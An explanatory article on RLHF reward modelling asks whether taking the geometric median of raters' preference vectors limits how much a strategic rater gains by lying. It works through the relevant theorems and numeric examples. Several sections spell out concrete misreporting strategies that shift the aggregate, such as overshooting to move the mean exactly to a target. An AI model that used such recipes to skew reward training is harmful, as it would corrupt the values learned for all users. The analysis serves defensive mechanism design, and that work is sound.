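# Does the geometric median of raters' preference vectors limit what a strategic rater can gain in reward model training?

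## How do raters' preferences become a reward model, and what could a rater gain by lying?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters (also called annotators, labelers or voters in the literature) read pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those picks. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, the reward, which should be high when people would like the output. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs with high rewards. A rater who can shift the reward model can therefore change how the finished language model responds to all its users.

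Raters disagree, and some care which views the reward model learns. A rater with firm views on how cautious a medical answer should be might choose labels for their effect on the reward model instead of reporting what they think of each answer. How much they gain depends on how the developer combines raters' preferences. One option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reported preferences. Statisticians value it because a few extreme reports cannot move it far. Whether it also leaves raters with little reason to lie is a separate, harder question.

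### From comparisons to scores

Reward modelling starts from comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of outputs a and b, the model puts the probability that a rater prefers a at

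P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The probability that a rater chooses one output over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the gap is zero, each output has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The output with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance if the gap is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if it is 2. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

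Training runs this backwards. The developer has the choices and looks for the rewards that make those choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

loss = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

Each comparison enters this sum as a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output, without the rater's identity. Standard practice pools all raters' comparisons into one loss and fits a single reward function to them, so the calculation never represents each rater's preferences separately. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption behind this practice, which is that raters are interchangeable and that when they conflict, one of them has made a noisy observation of a truth they share. That assumption is reasonable when raters are judging whether a summary gets its facts right, but much less so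 when two raters want different things from the system and both report their preferences accurately.

### Raters as vectors

To work out what one rater can do, one needs a description of that rater. Theorists get it from the linear reward model. A neural network turns each prompt and output into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(output) = θ · features(output).

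The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The list of weights θ is the rater's preference vector, which records how much that rater values each feature. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, an early open language model, and 12,288 for GPT-3.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with a theory called linear social choice, in which each participant has their own parameter vector, unknown to the developer. Its justification for linearity is that the last step of a reward model is already a weighted sum, so freezing the earlier layers makes the whole model linear in its features. The linear model is an idealisation, because developers usually train all the layers together, but *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz,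 Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard in theoretical work on RLHF.

In a made-up example, three raters judge answers on two features, detail and caution. Rater A has the vector (1, 1) and cares mildly about both. Rater B has (7, 1) and wants detail. Rater C has (4, 10) and mostly wants caution. They compare a long answer, with features (0.6, 0.2), and a guarded answer, with features (0.3, 0.4). B scores the long answer 4.4 and the guarded one 2.5, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, B chooses the long answer 87 per cent of the time. C scores them 4.4 and 5.2 and chooses the guarded answer 69 per cent of the time, while A is close to indifferent.

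Suppose the developer wants a single reward function for all three raters. Under the linear model, that function also has a vector of weights, so the developer has to choose one vector based on the raters' three.

### Three ways to combine them

The mean adds up the vectors and divides by the number of raters. Because rewards are linear, the mean vector gives every output the average of the raters' own rewards for it, which makes the mean a reasonable default.

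The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median, or middle value, separately on each axis. Here, that means the middle of the three weights on detail and the middle of the three weights on caution.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) defines the geometric median as the point z that minimises the average of the distances ‖z − θ‖ to the reported vectors. In the paper's mechanical picture, each rater pulls a point towards their own vector with a force of one unit, however far away that vector is, and the geometric median is where the pulls cancel. This point is unique unless all the vectors lie on one line. It has no general formula, so software finds it by successive approximation.

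For three raters, though, the balance point is easy to calculate. A and B are at the same height and C is above the midpoint between them, so by symmetry the balance point lies on the vertical line where detail equals 4. C pulls straight up with force one, so A and B must together pull down with force one. This happens when the three pulls are at 120 degrees to each other, which puts the balance point √3 above the line from A to B, at a caution weight of about 2.73.

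| Rule | Result when all are honest | Distance from C's vector | Result when C reports (4, 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4, 4) | 6 | (4, 10) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (4, 1) | 9 | (4, 1) |
| Geometric median | (4, 2.73) | 7.27 | (4, 2.73) |

All three rules give the same value for detail but different values for caution, where C is the outlier. Both medians give C less of what C wants than the mean does, even when nobody lies. The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes, unlike the mean and the geometric median. If the developer rotates the axes by 45 degrees and takes medians of "caution plus detail" and "caution minus detail", the coordinate-wise median moves from (4, 1) to (4, 4), even though no rater's preferences have changed.

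The last column of the table shows what happens when C lies. C wants the combined vector to be (4, 10), and reporting a caution weight of 28 instead of 10 moves the mean exactly there. The lie also changes the winner from the long answer to the guarded one. The long answer scores 0.4 above the guarded one under the honest mean, but 0.8 below it after the lie.

Nothing about this depends on the numbers. Take n raters, let m be the mean of the other n − 1 reports, and let t be the vector that the remaining rater wants. That rater need only report

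s = t + (n − 1)(t − m),

and the mean of all n reports is t. The rater overshoots by the gap between t and the others' mean, multiplied by the number of other raters. In a crowd of a thousand the lie is enormous, but it works just as well as in a crowd of three. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule with this defect arbitrarily manipulable, and they note that averaging is nevertheless the most widely used way of combining vectors in machine learning. A developer can blunt the attack by refusing extreme reports. If no two permitted vectors are further apart than D, one rater among n can move the mean by at most D/n. A rater who still has room to exaggerate would still gain a little by doing so.

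### Measuring what a lie is worth

A strategic rater has a target vector that they sincerely want the combined result to match, unlike a saboteur, who wants the result to be bad. The strategic rater reports whatever vector brings the result closest to that target. For now, "closest" means straight-line distance.

Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can ever do better by lying, whatever the others report. That is a yes-or-no property, and a rule can fail it badly or by a hair. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore measure the failure. Write R(s) for the result when the rater reports s and everyone else's reports stay fixed. The strategic gain is

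gain = ‖R(t) − t‖ / ‖R(s) − t‖, with s the best available lie.

The numerator is the distance between the result and the rater's target if the rater is honest, and the denominator is that distance after the best lie. A gain of 1 means lying is useless, and a gain of 2 means the best lie halves the distance. Under the mean, a rater can always reduce the denominator to zero by lying, so the gain has no limit. A rule is α-strategyproof if the gain is at most 1 + α for every target and all reports by the other raters. Strategyproofness is the case α = 0.

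The gain is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much a rater changed the reward model. A rater who cuts the distance from 0.002 to 0.001 has a gain of 2 but has barely changed the model. A rater who cuts it from 100 to 90 has a gain of only 1.11 but may have changed the model considerably.

In one dimension, the median has a gain of exactly 1. Suppose five raters each report a single number, such as a weight on caution. Four of the reports are 1, 2, 4 and 9, and the fifth rater's target is 7. If this rater reports honestly, the median is 4, which is lower than they would like. Reporting 100 leaves the median at 4, and reporting less than 4 moves it further from the target. The rater can bring about any result from 2 to 4 and none outside that range, and honesty already yields 4, the closest of these to 7. The same reasoning applies to any odd number of raters. The other reports fix an interval,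 and the median is the remaining rater's report if it lies inside that interval and the nearer endpoint if it does not. The honest report therefore gives the best available result for any target.

With an even number of raters, the median is usually defined as the midpoint between the two middle values, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that a rater can then gain by lying. Suppose two raters have targets 0 and 1. The honest midpoint is 0.5, but the rater who wants 0 can report −1 and get a midpoint of exactly 0. The remedy, which goes back to the economist Hervé Moulin in 1980, is to add fixed, fictitious votes to the real ones so that a single middle value always exists. Moulin also proved a more general result for single-peaked preferences, where each participant has a favourite point on a line and likes results less the further they lie from it on either side. Under this condition, every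 strategyproof rule that asks only for the favourite points, treats participants alike and never picks a result that everyone would trade for another is a median of the real votes and some fixed ones. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call the fixed votes phantom voters and treat Moulin's theorem as the classic result that later characterisations extend.

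The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. On a line, that point is the ordinary median, so the geometric median is Moulin's strategyproof rule in one dimension and seems a natural extension of it to higher dimensions. But Moulin's argument depends on a line having only two directions, so it does not carry over directly to preference vectors for language models, which have thousands of dimensions.

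### Why a rater might lie

A contractor who earns a fixed sum per label and will never use the model has little reason to lie strategically, and may be more tempted to hurry. The worry is about raters with a stake in the outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of labelers who systematically misreport to amplify particular biases and reinforce narratives they favour. El-Mhamdi and colleagues have in mind activists, companies and politicians who want recommendation and moderation systems to promote their views or products. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a platform's contracting process helps decide who the labelers are, which matters if motivated people sign up. These arguments about incentives do not show how often raters lie.

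Kleine Buening and colleagues examined a training method that estimates a reward function for each labeler, then looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. They proved that in the worst case one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the liar disagrees sharply with everybody else and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the liar, actually cares about. The others all put zero weight on that feature, so their reports don't offset the exaggeration. A plain mean has the same weakness, but the harm here is greater.

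Pooling all raters' comparisons does not avoid the problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the output to a randomly chosen alternative. Voters can profit from misreporting under Borda count, for instance by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last, so raters in a pooled system can have the same incentive. The equivalence holds for a reward model that can give each output any score, and Ge and colleagues point out that a linear reward model cannot reproduce Borda count in general. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, notes that the Borda interpretation also fails for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons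 without a separate reward model, when the pairs that raters see over-represent some kinds of answer. Borda count therefore describes only approximately what any deployed system rewards.

To lie well, a rater must also find out roughly what the others will report, work out the best response and risk exposure. For this reason, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure how much a rater can gain by lying, not just whether a rule is strategyproof. They reason that few raters will go to the trouble if the best lie brings the result only slightly closer to their preferences, whereas a large gain would make the effort worthwhile.

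The geometric median does prevent the kind of exaggeration that distorts the mean. Each rater pulls on the result with one unit of force at any distance, so when C reports 28 instead of 10, the pull keeps the same direction and the result does not move. C can still lie about the direction. On a line this doesn't help, because the only other direction is away from C's target. In a plane or higher-dimensional space there are infinitely many directions, and one of them may bring the result closer to C's target than the honest one does. El-Mhamdi and colleagues bound this advantage for large crowds of independent raters, but the same question applies to a crowd of any size. Suppose every rater reports a vector, the developer uses the geometric median of the reports as the reward model's weights, and one rater with target t knows all the other reports and may report any vector s. How many times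 further from t is the result when that rater reports t than when they report the best possible s?

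## How far can one rater move the geometric median, and does lying help?

Each rater pulls on the geometric median with equal force, so one rater among many usually moves it only slightly. For some arrangements of the other reports, though, reporting honestly leaves the median several times further from the rater's target than the best lie would.

### Why every rater pulls equally hard

The equal pulls follow from minimising total distance. What matters at any point z is how a small step changes the distance to each report. A step straight towards a report shortens the distance to it by the length of the step, whether the report is 1 unit away or 1,000. A step at right angles to that line leaves the distance almost unchanged. A report θ therefore pulls on z with the arrow

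(θ − z) / ‖θ − z‖,

which always has length 1. At the geometric median no small step reduces the total, so the arrows add up to zero. Möttönen, Oja and colleagues (2023), in *The Asymptotic Properties of the One-Sample Spatial Rank Methods*, state the same condition for what statisticians call the spatial median, which is another name for the geometric median. The mean minimises the total squared distance instead, which makes each pull on it proportional to distance.

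A report pulls z with a unit arrow unless z coincides with that report. In that case, a step in any direction lengthens the distance to the report, so the report has no single direction of pull. Instead, it holds z in place against any combined pull from the others of up to one unit. A rater can therefore bring the result to a chosen point by reporting that point, as long as the others' combined pull there is no more than one unit.

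### Which results are within reach?

One rater can move the geometric median to exactly those points where the other raters' combined pull has length at most 1. At any other point, their pull is too strong for a single report to balance. If there are V other raters, the condition is equivalent to their average pull having length at most 1/V. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this set of points the achievable set. It depends only on the other raters' reports, not on the rater's own target.

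Raters A and B from the earlier example have vectors (1, 1) and (7, 1). Rater C can move the median to any point where the unit arrows toward A and B add up to one unit or less, which happens when the angle between them is at least 120 degrees. Close to the line between A and B, the arrows point in nearly opposite directions and almost cancel, while further from the line the angle narrows and their sum grows. The points C can reach therefore form a lens with its tips at A and B, extending √3 above and below the line at its thickest. C's honest result, (4, 2.73), is the top of the lens. C's target of (4, 10) lies straight above it, so no other point in the lens is closer to the target, and C cannot gain by exaggerating or by lying about direction.

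C gets this result because the example is symmetric. A rater whose target lies inside the achievable set can report it and get exactly what they want. If the target lies outside, an honest report puts the median at the point on the edge of the set where the others' combined pull has length 1 and points directly away from the target. The rater would prefer the point in the set nearest to the target, but the definition of the geometric median does not guarantee that these are the same point.

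### A lie that works

El-Mhamdi and colleagues separate the two points with an example of three raters. As before, the first number in each vector is the weight on detail and the second is the weight on caution. One rater reports (0, 0). Another wants so much detail that their vector is very far to the right, so their arrow points right from anywhere near (0, 0). The strategic rater's target is (0, 3.46), with a large weight on caution and none on detail.

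If the strategic rater is honest, the three unit arrows can cancel only where they are 120 degrees apart, which is at (1, 1.73), 2 units from the target. If the rater reports (1.5, 2.60) instead, the first rater's arrow from that point is down and to the left, the second's is to the right, and their sum is exactly one unit long. The strategic rater's report can balance that pull, so the geometric median stays at (1.5, 2.60), 1.73 units from the target. Lying therefore reduces the distance by a factor of 2/√3, or about 1.15.

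The rater lies by pretending to care about detail. Compared with honest reporting, the lie adds 0.87 to the weight on caution, which the rater wants, but also adds 0.5 to the weight on detail.

The size of the gain comes from an angle. Near these results, the edge of the achievable set is a straight line that starts at the first rater's vector and climbs to the right at 60 degrees. The shortest way from the target to that line is the perpendicular. The honest result lies off the perpendicular, because the line from it to the target makes an angle of 30 degrees with the perpendicular. Along a straight edge, an angle φ between the two gives

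gain = 1 / cos φ,

and 1/cos 30° is 2/√3. With only two other raters the angle can never be wider than this, wherever their vectors lie. The lens has the same 30-degree limit, which the angle approaches near its tips. So in a group of three, no lie can achieve a gain above about 1.15.

A gain of 1.15 shows that the geometric median is not strategyproof, which economists have known in another form since the 1980s. *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (Kim and Roush, 1984) considers rules that combine points in a plane when every participant wants the result as close as possible to their own point. It proves that any such rule that is strategyproof, treats participants alike and responds continuously to their reports must be a version of the coordinate-wise median, possibly with phantom votes added on each axis, and the geometric median is not one of these versions.

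Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proved a similar result for every finite number of dimensions. It covers rules that treat participants alike, return the shared vector when everyone reports the same one, shift with the reports when they all shift together, and prevent any one participant from moving the result arbitrarily far. If such a rule is strategyproof, it works separately along a fixed set of perpendicular axes, and on each axis it picks the report with a fixed rank, such as the middle one. The geometric median satisfies the four conditions for any odd number of raters of three or more. But it has no fixed axes, because it rotates with the reports when they all rotate together, as Möttönen and colleagues note. It is therefore not strategyproof in two or more dimensions.

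Jia's proof starts by observing that a strategyproof rule must always give a participant the achievable result nearest their true preference, since otherwise they could lie to reach it. Jia also shows that every continuous strategyproof rule ignores exaggeration, meaning that the result doesn't change when a participant moves their report further from it along the same line. The geometric median ignores exaggeration but doesn't always give participants their nearest achievable result. Its resistance to exaggeration, the property that makes it attractive, is therefore necessary for strategyproofness but not sufficient.

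### How firmly a crowd holds the result

With a thousand other raters, the achievable set has no simple exact shape, but it can be approximated well. At g, the geometric median of the other V reports, the raters' arrows cancel. A small step δ from g along the line to a rater leaves that rater's arrow unchanged, while a sideways step tilts it back towards g by about the length of δ divided by r, the rater's distance from g. Each rater therefore resists only sideways movement, and nearby raters resist it more strongly than distant ones.

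The curvature matrix H records this resistance for the whole crowd:

H = average over the other raters of (1/r)(I − uuᵀ).

Here u is the unit arrow from g to the rater. The identity matrix I leaves the step as it is, and subtracting uuᵀ removes the part of the step that lies along u, so that only the sideways part remains. After a small step δ, the crowd's average pull is close to −Hδ. The achievable set consists of the points where the average pull has length at most 1/V, which gives

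‖Hδ‖ ≤ 1/V.

This describes an ellipsoid centred on g, whose axes are the eigenvectors of H. Along each axis, the eigenvalue λ measures the crowd's resistance, and the ellipsoid extends 1/(Vλ) from g. When V is large, the ellipsoid is small and the approximation becomes accurate.

Suppose 1,000 other raters are all at distance 1 from the geometric median and spread evenly in every direction in five dimensions. On average, one fifth of any step is directly toward or away from a rater (in the sense that the average of uuᵀ is I/5), so the other four fifths meets resistance and every λ is 0.8. One more rater can then move the median by at most 1/(1,000 × 0.8), or 0.00125. The limit would be 0.002 in two dimensions and almost exactly 0.001 in 4,096 dimensions. Doubling every rater's distance from the median doubles the limit. One rater's influence in an evenly spread crowd is therefore roughly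 the typical disagreement between raters divided by the number of raters.

An ordinary rater in this crowd moves the geometric median at least as far as the mean. A rater at distance 1 who joins and reports honestly moves the geometric median by 0.00125 and the mean by about 0.001. At distance 100, the report moves the mean by 0.1 but the geometric median still by only 0.00125.

Cardot, Cénac and Zitt (2011), in *Efficient and fast estimation of the geometric median in Hilbert spaces*, derive the same H and show that an observation's influence per unit of weight is at most the inverse of a lower bound on the eigenvalues of H, however far away the observation lies. Multiplying this limit by one rater's weight, which is about 1/V when there are many raters, gives the longest half-axis of the ellipsoid.

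When the crowd is evenly spread, a rater also gains nothing by lying, at least in this approximation. All the eigenvalues are equal, so the ellipsoid is a ball, and the crowd's pull at any point on its surface is directly toward the centre. If a rater whose target is outside the ball reports honestly, the result moves to the point where the line from the centre to the target crosses the surface, which is the point of the ball nearest the target.

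### Crowds that barely resist

These figures depend on how the other reports are arranged. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) gives a limit that holds for any arrangement. If all 1,000 other reports lie within distance 1 of some point, one more report cannot move the geometric median more than about 2.002 from that point. That limit is more than a thousand times larger than 0.00125, but the mean has no limit at all. A version of the bound also holds when a minority of raters collude.

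Part of that difference reflects a real weakness. *Linear-Time User-Level DP-SCO via Robust Statistics* (2025), a paper on privacy-preserving optimisation, gives an example with four reports that lie almost on a line. Two are at (0, 0), one is at (1, 0) and one is at (1, α), where α is a tiny number. Their geometric median is (0, 0). If one of the reports at (0, 0) moves to (0, α) and the report at (1, α) moves to (1, 0), the geometric median jumps to (1, 0). These two changes of size α move it by a whole unit, however small α is. The first change alone moves it half way, because the four reports then form a thin rectangle whose centre is the geometric median.

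The formula for H explains the jump. Reports that are nearly on one line resist sideways movement of the median but hardly resist movement along the line, because the opposing pulls from the two ends stay almost the same as the median moves between them. If the reports are exactly on a line, with half at each end, every point in between is a geometric median, just as any value between the middle two is a median of an even number of values. Spreading the reports slightly off the line makes the median unique again, but a small pull can still move it far along the line.

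### Why no α covers every case

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use such a crowd to prove in Theorem 1 that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α, even when the other reports do not all lie on a line. This means that no limit on a rater's gain from lying holds for every arrangement of reports and every target.

Their crowd consists of four equal camps, with vectors (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1). When X is large, the raters are split over detail and nearly agree on caution, so detail is a polarised direction, one along which raters' vectors spread much more widely than along others. By symmetry the camps' geometric median is (0, 0), and the eigenvalues of H there are

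1 / (1 + X²)^1.5 for detail and X² / (1 + X²)^1.5 for caution.

The paper's version of this matrix has an extra factor of one quarter, apparently by mistake. This factor changes the size of the ellipse but not its shape or the gain. The crowd resists changes in caution X² times as strongly as changes in detail.

If X is 10 and each camp has 2,500 raters, one more rater can move the weight on detail by about 0.10 in either direction, but the weight on caution by only 0.001. The achievable set is an ellipse a hundred times as long as it is wide. If the 10,000 raters were instead spread evenly around a circle of radius 10, one more could move the result by 0.002 in any direction, so polarisation makes the rater about fifty times as influential on the disputed feature.

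On an ellipse this flat, the honest pull can meet the edge at an angle far from perpendicular. Suppose a rater's honest report brings the result to (0.101, 0.000101), near the right-hand end of the ellipse, and their target lies a little further out, in a direction 5.7 degrees above the horizontal. The edge at that point slopes 5.7 degrees below the horizontal, so the line from the honest result to the target runs almost along the edge, 79 degrees away from the perpendicular, and 1/cos 79° is about 5. By tilting their pull about half a degree towards the detail axis, the rater can slide the result along the edge while keeping it close to the target. The lie gives up a little caution, which the crowd strongly resists changing, and gains nearly all the extra detail the rater wanted.

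For these four camps, the greatest possible gain in a large crowd approaches

(1 + X²) / (2X).

This equals 1 when X is 1, because the camps then form a square and the achievable set is approximately a disc. It is 5.05 when X is 10 and about 50 when X is 100. The gain can exceed any proposed limit if X is large enough and there are enough raters, for that X, to make the ellipse accurate. The proof by El-Mhamdi and colleagues uses a less efficient lie and guarantees only a quarter of this gain, which still grows without limit. Their later theorem for independent raters limits the gain using the skewness of H, which measures how unequal the resistance is.

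### Where the target has to be

El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that an incentive to lie as strong as a fivefold gain is unlikely in practice, because their proof puts the strategic rater's target in a very precise place. The target's distance from the honest result is V to the power −1.5, where V is the number of other raters. For 10,000 other raters, that is one millionth of a unit.

The example with X = 10 shows how quickly the advantage fades. Keep the target on the same line from the honest result, so that the honest result does not change, and move it further out:

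| Distance to target if honest | Distance after the best lie | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 4.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.00053 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 1.05 |

The camps are about 10 units from the centre. Even at a distance of 0.01, the best lie improves the ratio by only 5 per cent.

A simple inequality lies behind this. The honest result and the result of the best lie both belong to the achievable set, so they can be no further apart than its greatest width, W. If the best lie leaves the result at distance d from the target, then

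gain ≤ 1 + W/d.

A rater can therefore gain a lot only if their target is no farther from the achievable set than roughly the set's width. In a large crowd with reasonable resistance in every direction, the set is tiny, so few raters will have such targets. For the thousand evenly spread raters, W is 0.0025, so a rater whose target is still 1 unit away after the best lie has a gain of at most 1.0025. This bound does not depend on the argument that the set is a ball.

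In the example with four camps, lying can bring the result more than twice as close to a rater's target only if the honest result falls near one end of the ellipse, in roughly the outer eighth of the distance from the centre to the tip. If the target lies straight out along either axis, the honest report is best.

The four-camp crowd is therefore a poor illustration of its own members' incentives. Suppose the additional rater belongs to the camp at (10, 1) and shares its target exactly. If the rater reports honestly, the result is about 9.95 units from that target. The best lie brings it closer by roughly 0.0005, a gain of 1.00005. A rater with moderate views, whose target lies just beyond the tip of the ellipse, could have a gain of nearly 5, but the absolute improvement would be even smaller, at less than 0.0001 in the first row of the table.

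## How large can the gain be when there are many independent raters?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues designed the four-camp crowd so that a rater would gain by lying, and a developer has no special reason to expect such a crowd. Their main theorem instead assumes that the other raters' reports are independent draws from the same probability distribution. As the number of raters grows, the greatest possible gain settles near a limit that depends on the distribution's shape. In that limit, lying gains at most 6 per cent over honesty unless more than half of the raters' disagreement, in a sense made exact below, lies along a single direction. If raters disagree almost entirely about one issue, the gain can still be severalfold.

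### What the theorem promises

Ordinary α-strategyproofness covers every arrangement of reports, which is why the geometric median fails it for every α. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask for less in their Definition 3. They call a rule asymptotically α-strategyproof for a given distribution if, for any margins ε and δ above zero, there is a number V₀ such that with V₀ or more other raters

gain ≤ 1 + α + ε for every target and every lie, with probability at least 1 − δ.

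The probability is only over the draw of the other raters' reports. For all but a fraction δ of draws, the bound holds for every target at once, so it applies even if the strategic rater wants something very unusual and reads all the other reports before choosing a lie. By contrast, Bayesian incentive compatibility, a common condition in economics, concerns only a participant's expected gain.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no α covers every case, because here α depends on the distribution. A more polarised distribution has a larger α.

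The theorem also requires the distribution to be smooth in the sense of Assumption 1 in the paper. The reports must have at least five dimensions and fall in a convex open region, which may be the whole space, where they have a continuously differentiable probability density. Their average distance from the origin must be finite. Normal distributions in five or more dimensions meet these conditions. So do crowds with separate camps, as long as opinions within each camp vary smoothly in every direction.

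Requiring a density excludes some plausible crowds of raters. It excludes crowds in which two raters have a positive chance of submitting exactly the same vector, or in which a sizeable fraction of raters give some feature a weight of exactly zero. It also excludes weights that must add up to 1, because they confine the reports to a flat slice of the space with no volume.

The assumption is about what the other raters report. Even if they all lie, the theorem still applies to the remaining rater as long as the lies are independent draws from a suitable distribution.

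Under these conditions, Theorem 2 states that the geometric median is asymptotically α-strategyproof with α equal to the skewness of H. This H is the curvature matrix from the previous section, averaged over the whole distribution instead of a particular set of raters, and taken at the distribution's own geometric median. Its skewness is

the largest value of ‖Hu‖ / (uᵀHu) − 1 over all arrows u of length 1.

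The formula measures how far H can turn a vector. Since uᵀHu equals ‖Hu‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between u and Hu, the fraction is 1/cos φ. If the crowd resists equally in every direction, H only stretches or shrinks vectors, so the angle and the skewness are both zero. If the crowd resists more in some directions than others, H turns most vectors towards the directions of strong resistance. Doubling H doesn't change any of the angles, so skewness depends on how unequal the resistance is across directions, not on its overall strength.

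### Why the angle limits the gain

The proof starts from the approximate achievable set, which is the ellipsoid of steps δ from the crowd's median with ‖Hδ‖ ≤ 1/V. A rater whose target lies inside this set gets that target by reporting honestly, so the proof only needs to consider targets outside the set.

Suppose a rater whose target lies outside the ellipsoid reports honestly, and the result lands at δ, on the ellipsoid's surface. The crowd's average pull there is −Hδ, and the rater's own pull cancels it, so the rater pulls in the direction of Hδ. Let u be the unit vector in that direction. An honest rater pulls straight towards the target, so the target lies at some distance D from the result in the direction u.

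The best lie depends on how the surface is tilted at that point. Because ‖Hδ‖ is constant on the surface and increases fastest in the direction H(Hδ), the perpendicular to the surface points along Hu. The angle between the honest pull and this perpendicular is φ, the angle between u and Hu.

An ellipsoid has no dents, so it lies entirely on one side of the flat plane that touches it at the honest result. Whatever the rater reports, the outcome stays on that side of the plane. The target's distance from the plane is D cos φ, so no lie can bring the outcome closer than that, and

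gain ≤ D / (D cos φ) = 1 / cos φ.

The same formula holds for the three-rater example, where the edge of the achievable set was a straight line. The theorem's α comes from the widest angle that H can produce.

The distance D cancels, so the theorem holds for every target without assumptions about them. The bound is close to exact when D is very small, because the surface then hardly curves away from the plane before reaching the point nearest the target, so no smaller α would be correct for all targets. When D is large, the surface curves away early and the true gain is well below 1/cos φ.

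### From an infinite crowd to a finite one

In a finite crowd the achievable set is only roughly an ellipsoid. If it had a dent, part of it could lie beyond the plane and the argument would fail. El-Mhamdi and colleagues deal with this in a lemma that names four conditions on a small ball around the median of the other reports:

- the crowd's average distance is smooth there, which holds when no report lies in or right beside the ball;
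- at the edge of the ball the crowd pulls inwards with an average force above 1/V, which keeps the achievable set inside;
- the crowd's resistance changes slowly enough across the ball for the achievable set to be convex;
- the skewness of the curvature matrix is at most α throughout the ball.

Any set of reports that meets these conditions limits the gain to 1 + α. The lemma contains no probabilities, and independence is needed only to show that a large random group of raters almost always meets the conditions.

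The main threat is a single report very near the median, because it could make the resistance change sharply over a tiny distance. A report at distance r from the median contributes resistance proportional to 1/r, and this contribution changes at a rate of about 1/r² as the median moves.

Reports close to the median are rarer in higher dimensions. The chance that a random report falls within a small distance ε of the median is proportional to ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions. The nearest of V reports is therefore typically about V^(−1/d) away, measured in units of the crowd's overall spread. For a million raters, this distance is 0.001 in two dimensions, 0.03 in four, 0.06 in five and 0.87 in a hundred.

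The proof requires at least five dimensions because of how the sampling error compares with the distance to the nearest rater. The median of V raters differs from the distribution's median by about 1/√V, or 0.001 for a million raters, and the proof has to show that the curvature matrix is nearly the same at both points. Moving between them changes the contribution of a rater at distance r by roughly the gap divided by r², and the proof allows for every rater being as close as the nearest one. The gap must therefore become negligible compared with the square of the nearest distance, which means V^(−1/2) must shrink faster than V^(−2/d). This happens only when the number of dimensions, d, is greater than 4. In four dimensions, both quantities are about 0.001 for a million raters and shrink at the same rate as raters are added. Another step, which controls how fast the resistance changes, needs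 the average of 1/r⁴ to be finite, and this also requires at least five dimensions.

The requirement of at least five dimensions may come from the method of proof more than from the geometric median itself. The classical limit theorems that Möttönen and colleagues review require only two dimensions and a continuous, bounded density near the median. Under those conditions, the sample median approaches the true one with an error of order 1/√V, and the sample version of H approaches the true H. A rough estimate suggests that the bound on lying also holds in two dimensions, though El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not prove this. One rater's achievable set is only about 1/V across, while the nearest report is about 1/√V away, which is some thirty times further for a thousand raters. Reward models have thousands of features, so they easily meet the five-dimension minimum anyway.

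### How many raters are enough?

Under Definition 3, some V₀ exists, but the proof gives no usable value for it. V₀ has to exceed several thresholds that depend on quantities a developer doesn't know before collecting the data: the density of reports at the median, the smallest eigenvalue of H, how quickly H changes near the median, and how sensitive the skewness of H is to small errors.

Where a threshold can be calculated, it is very conservative. For example, if raters in five dimensions are evenly spread and all very close to distance 1 from the median, every eigenvalue of H is about 0.8. One step of the proof requires every entry of the sample matrix to be close to its true value. If "close" means within 0.05 and the overall failure probability δ is 5 per cent, of which the proof assigns one eighth to this step, the formula requires about 73,000 raters. Yet with only 1,000 raters, the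 typical error in a diagonal entry is about 0.007. The formula uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and is usually far from tight.

A developer who already has the reports can avoid much of this difficulty. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that, with sufficiently many voters, the reports can be used in place of the unknown distribution. The developer can compute the geometric median, then H at that point, then the skewness. This gives an estimate of α for these raters, and checking the lemma's four conditions would turn the estimate into a guarantee.

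### How large is α?

Finding the largest angle over all possible arrows sounds laborious in 4,096 dimensions, but two eigenvalues are enough. Let Λ be the ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Proposition 2 in the paper places the skewness between two limits:

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 ≤ skewness ≤ Λ − 1.

The lower and upper limits are far apart for polarised crowds. If Λ is 100, they are 4.05 and 99. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the lower limit is the exact value in two dimensions and leave the other cases open.

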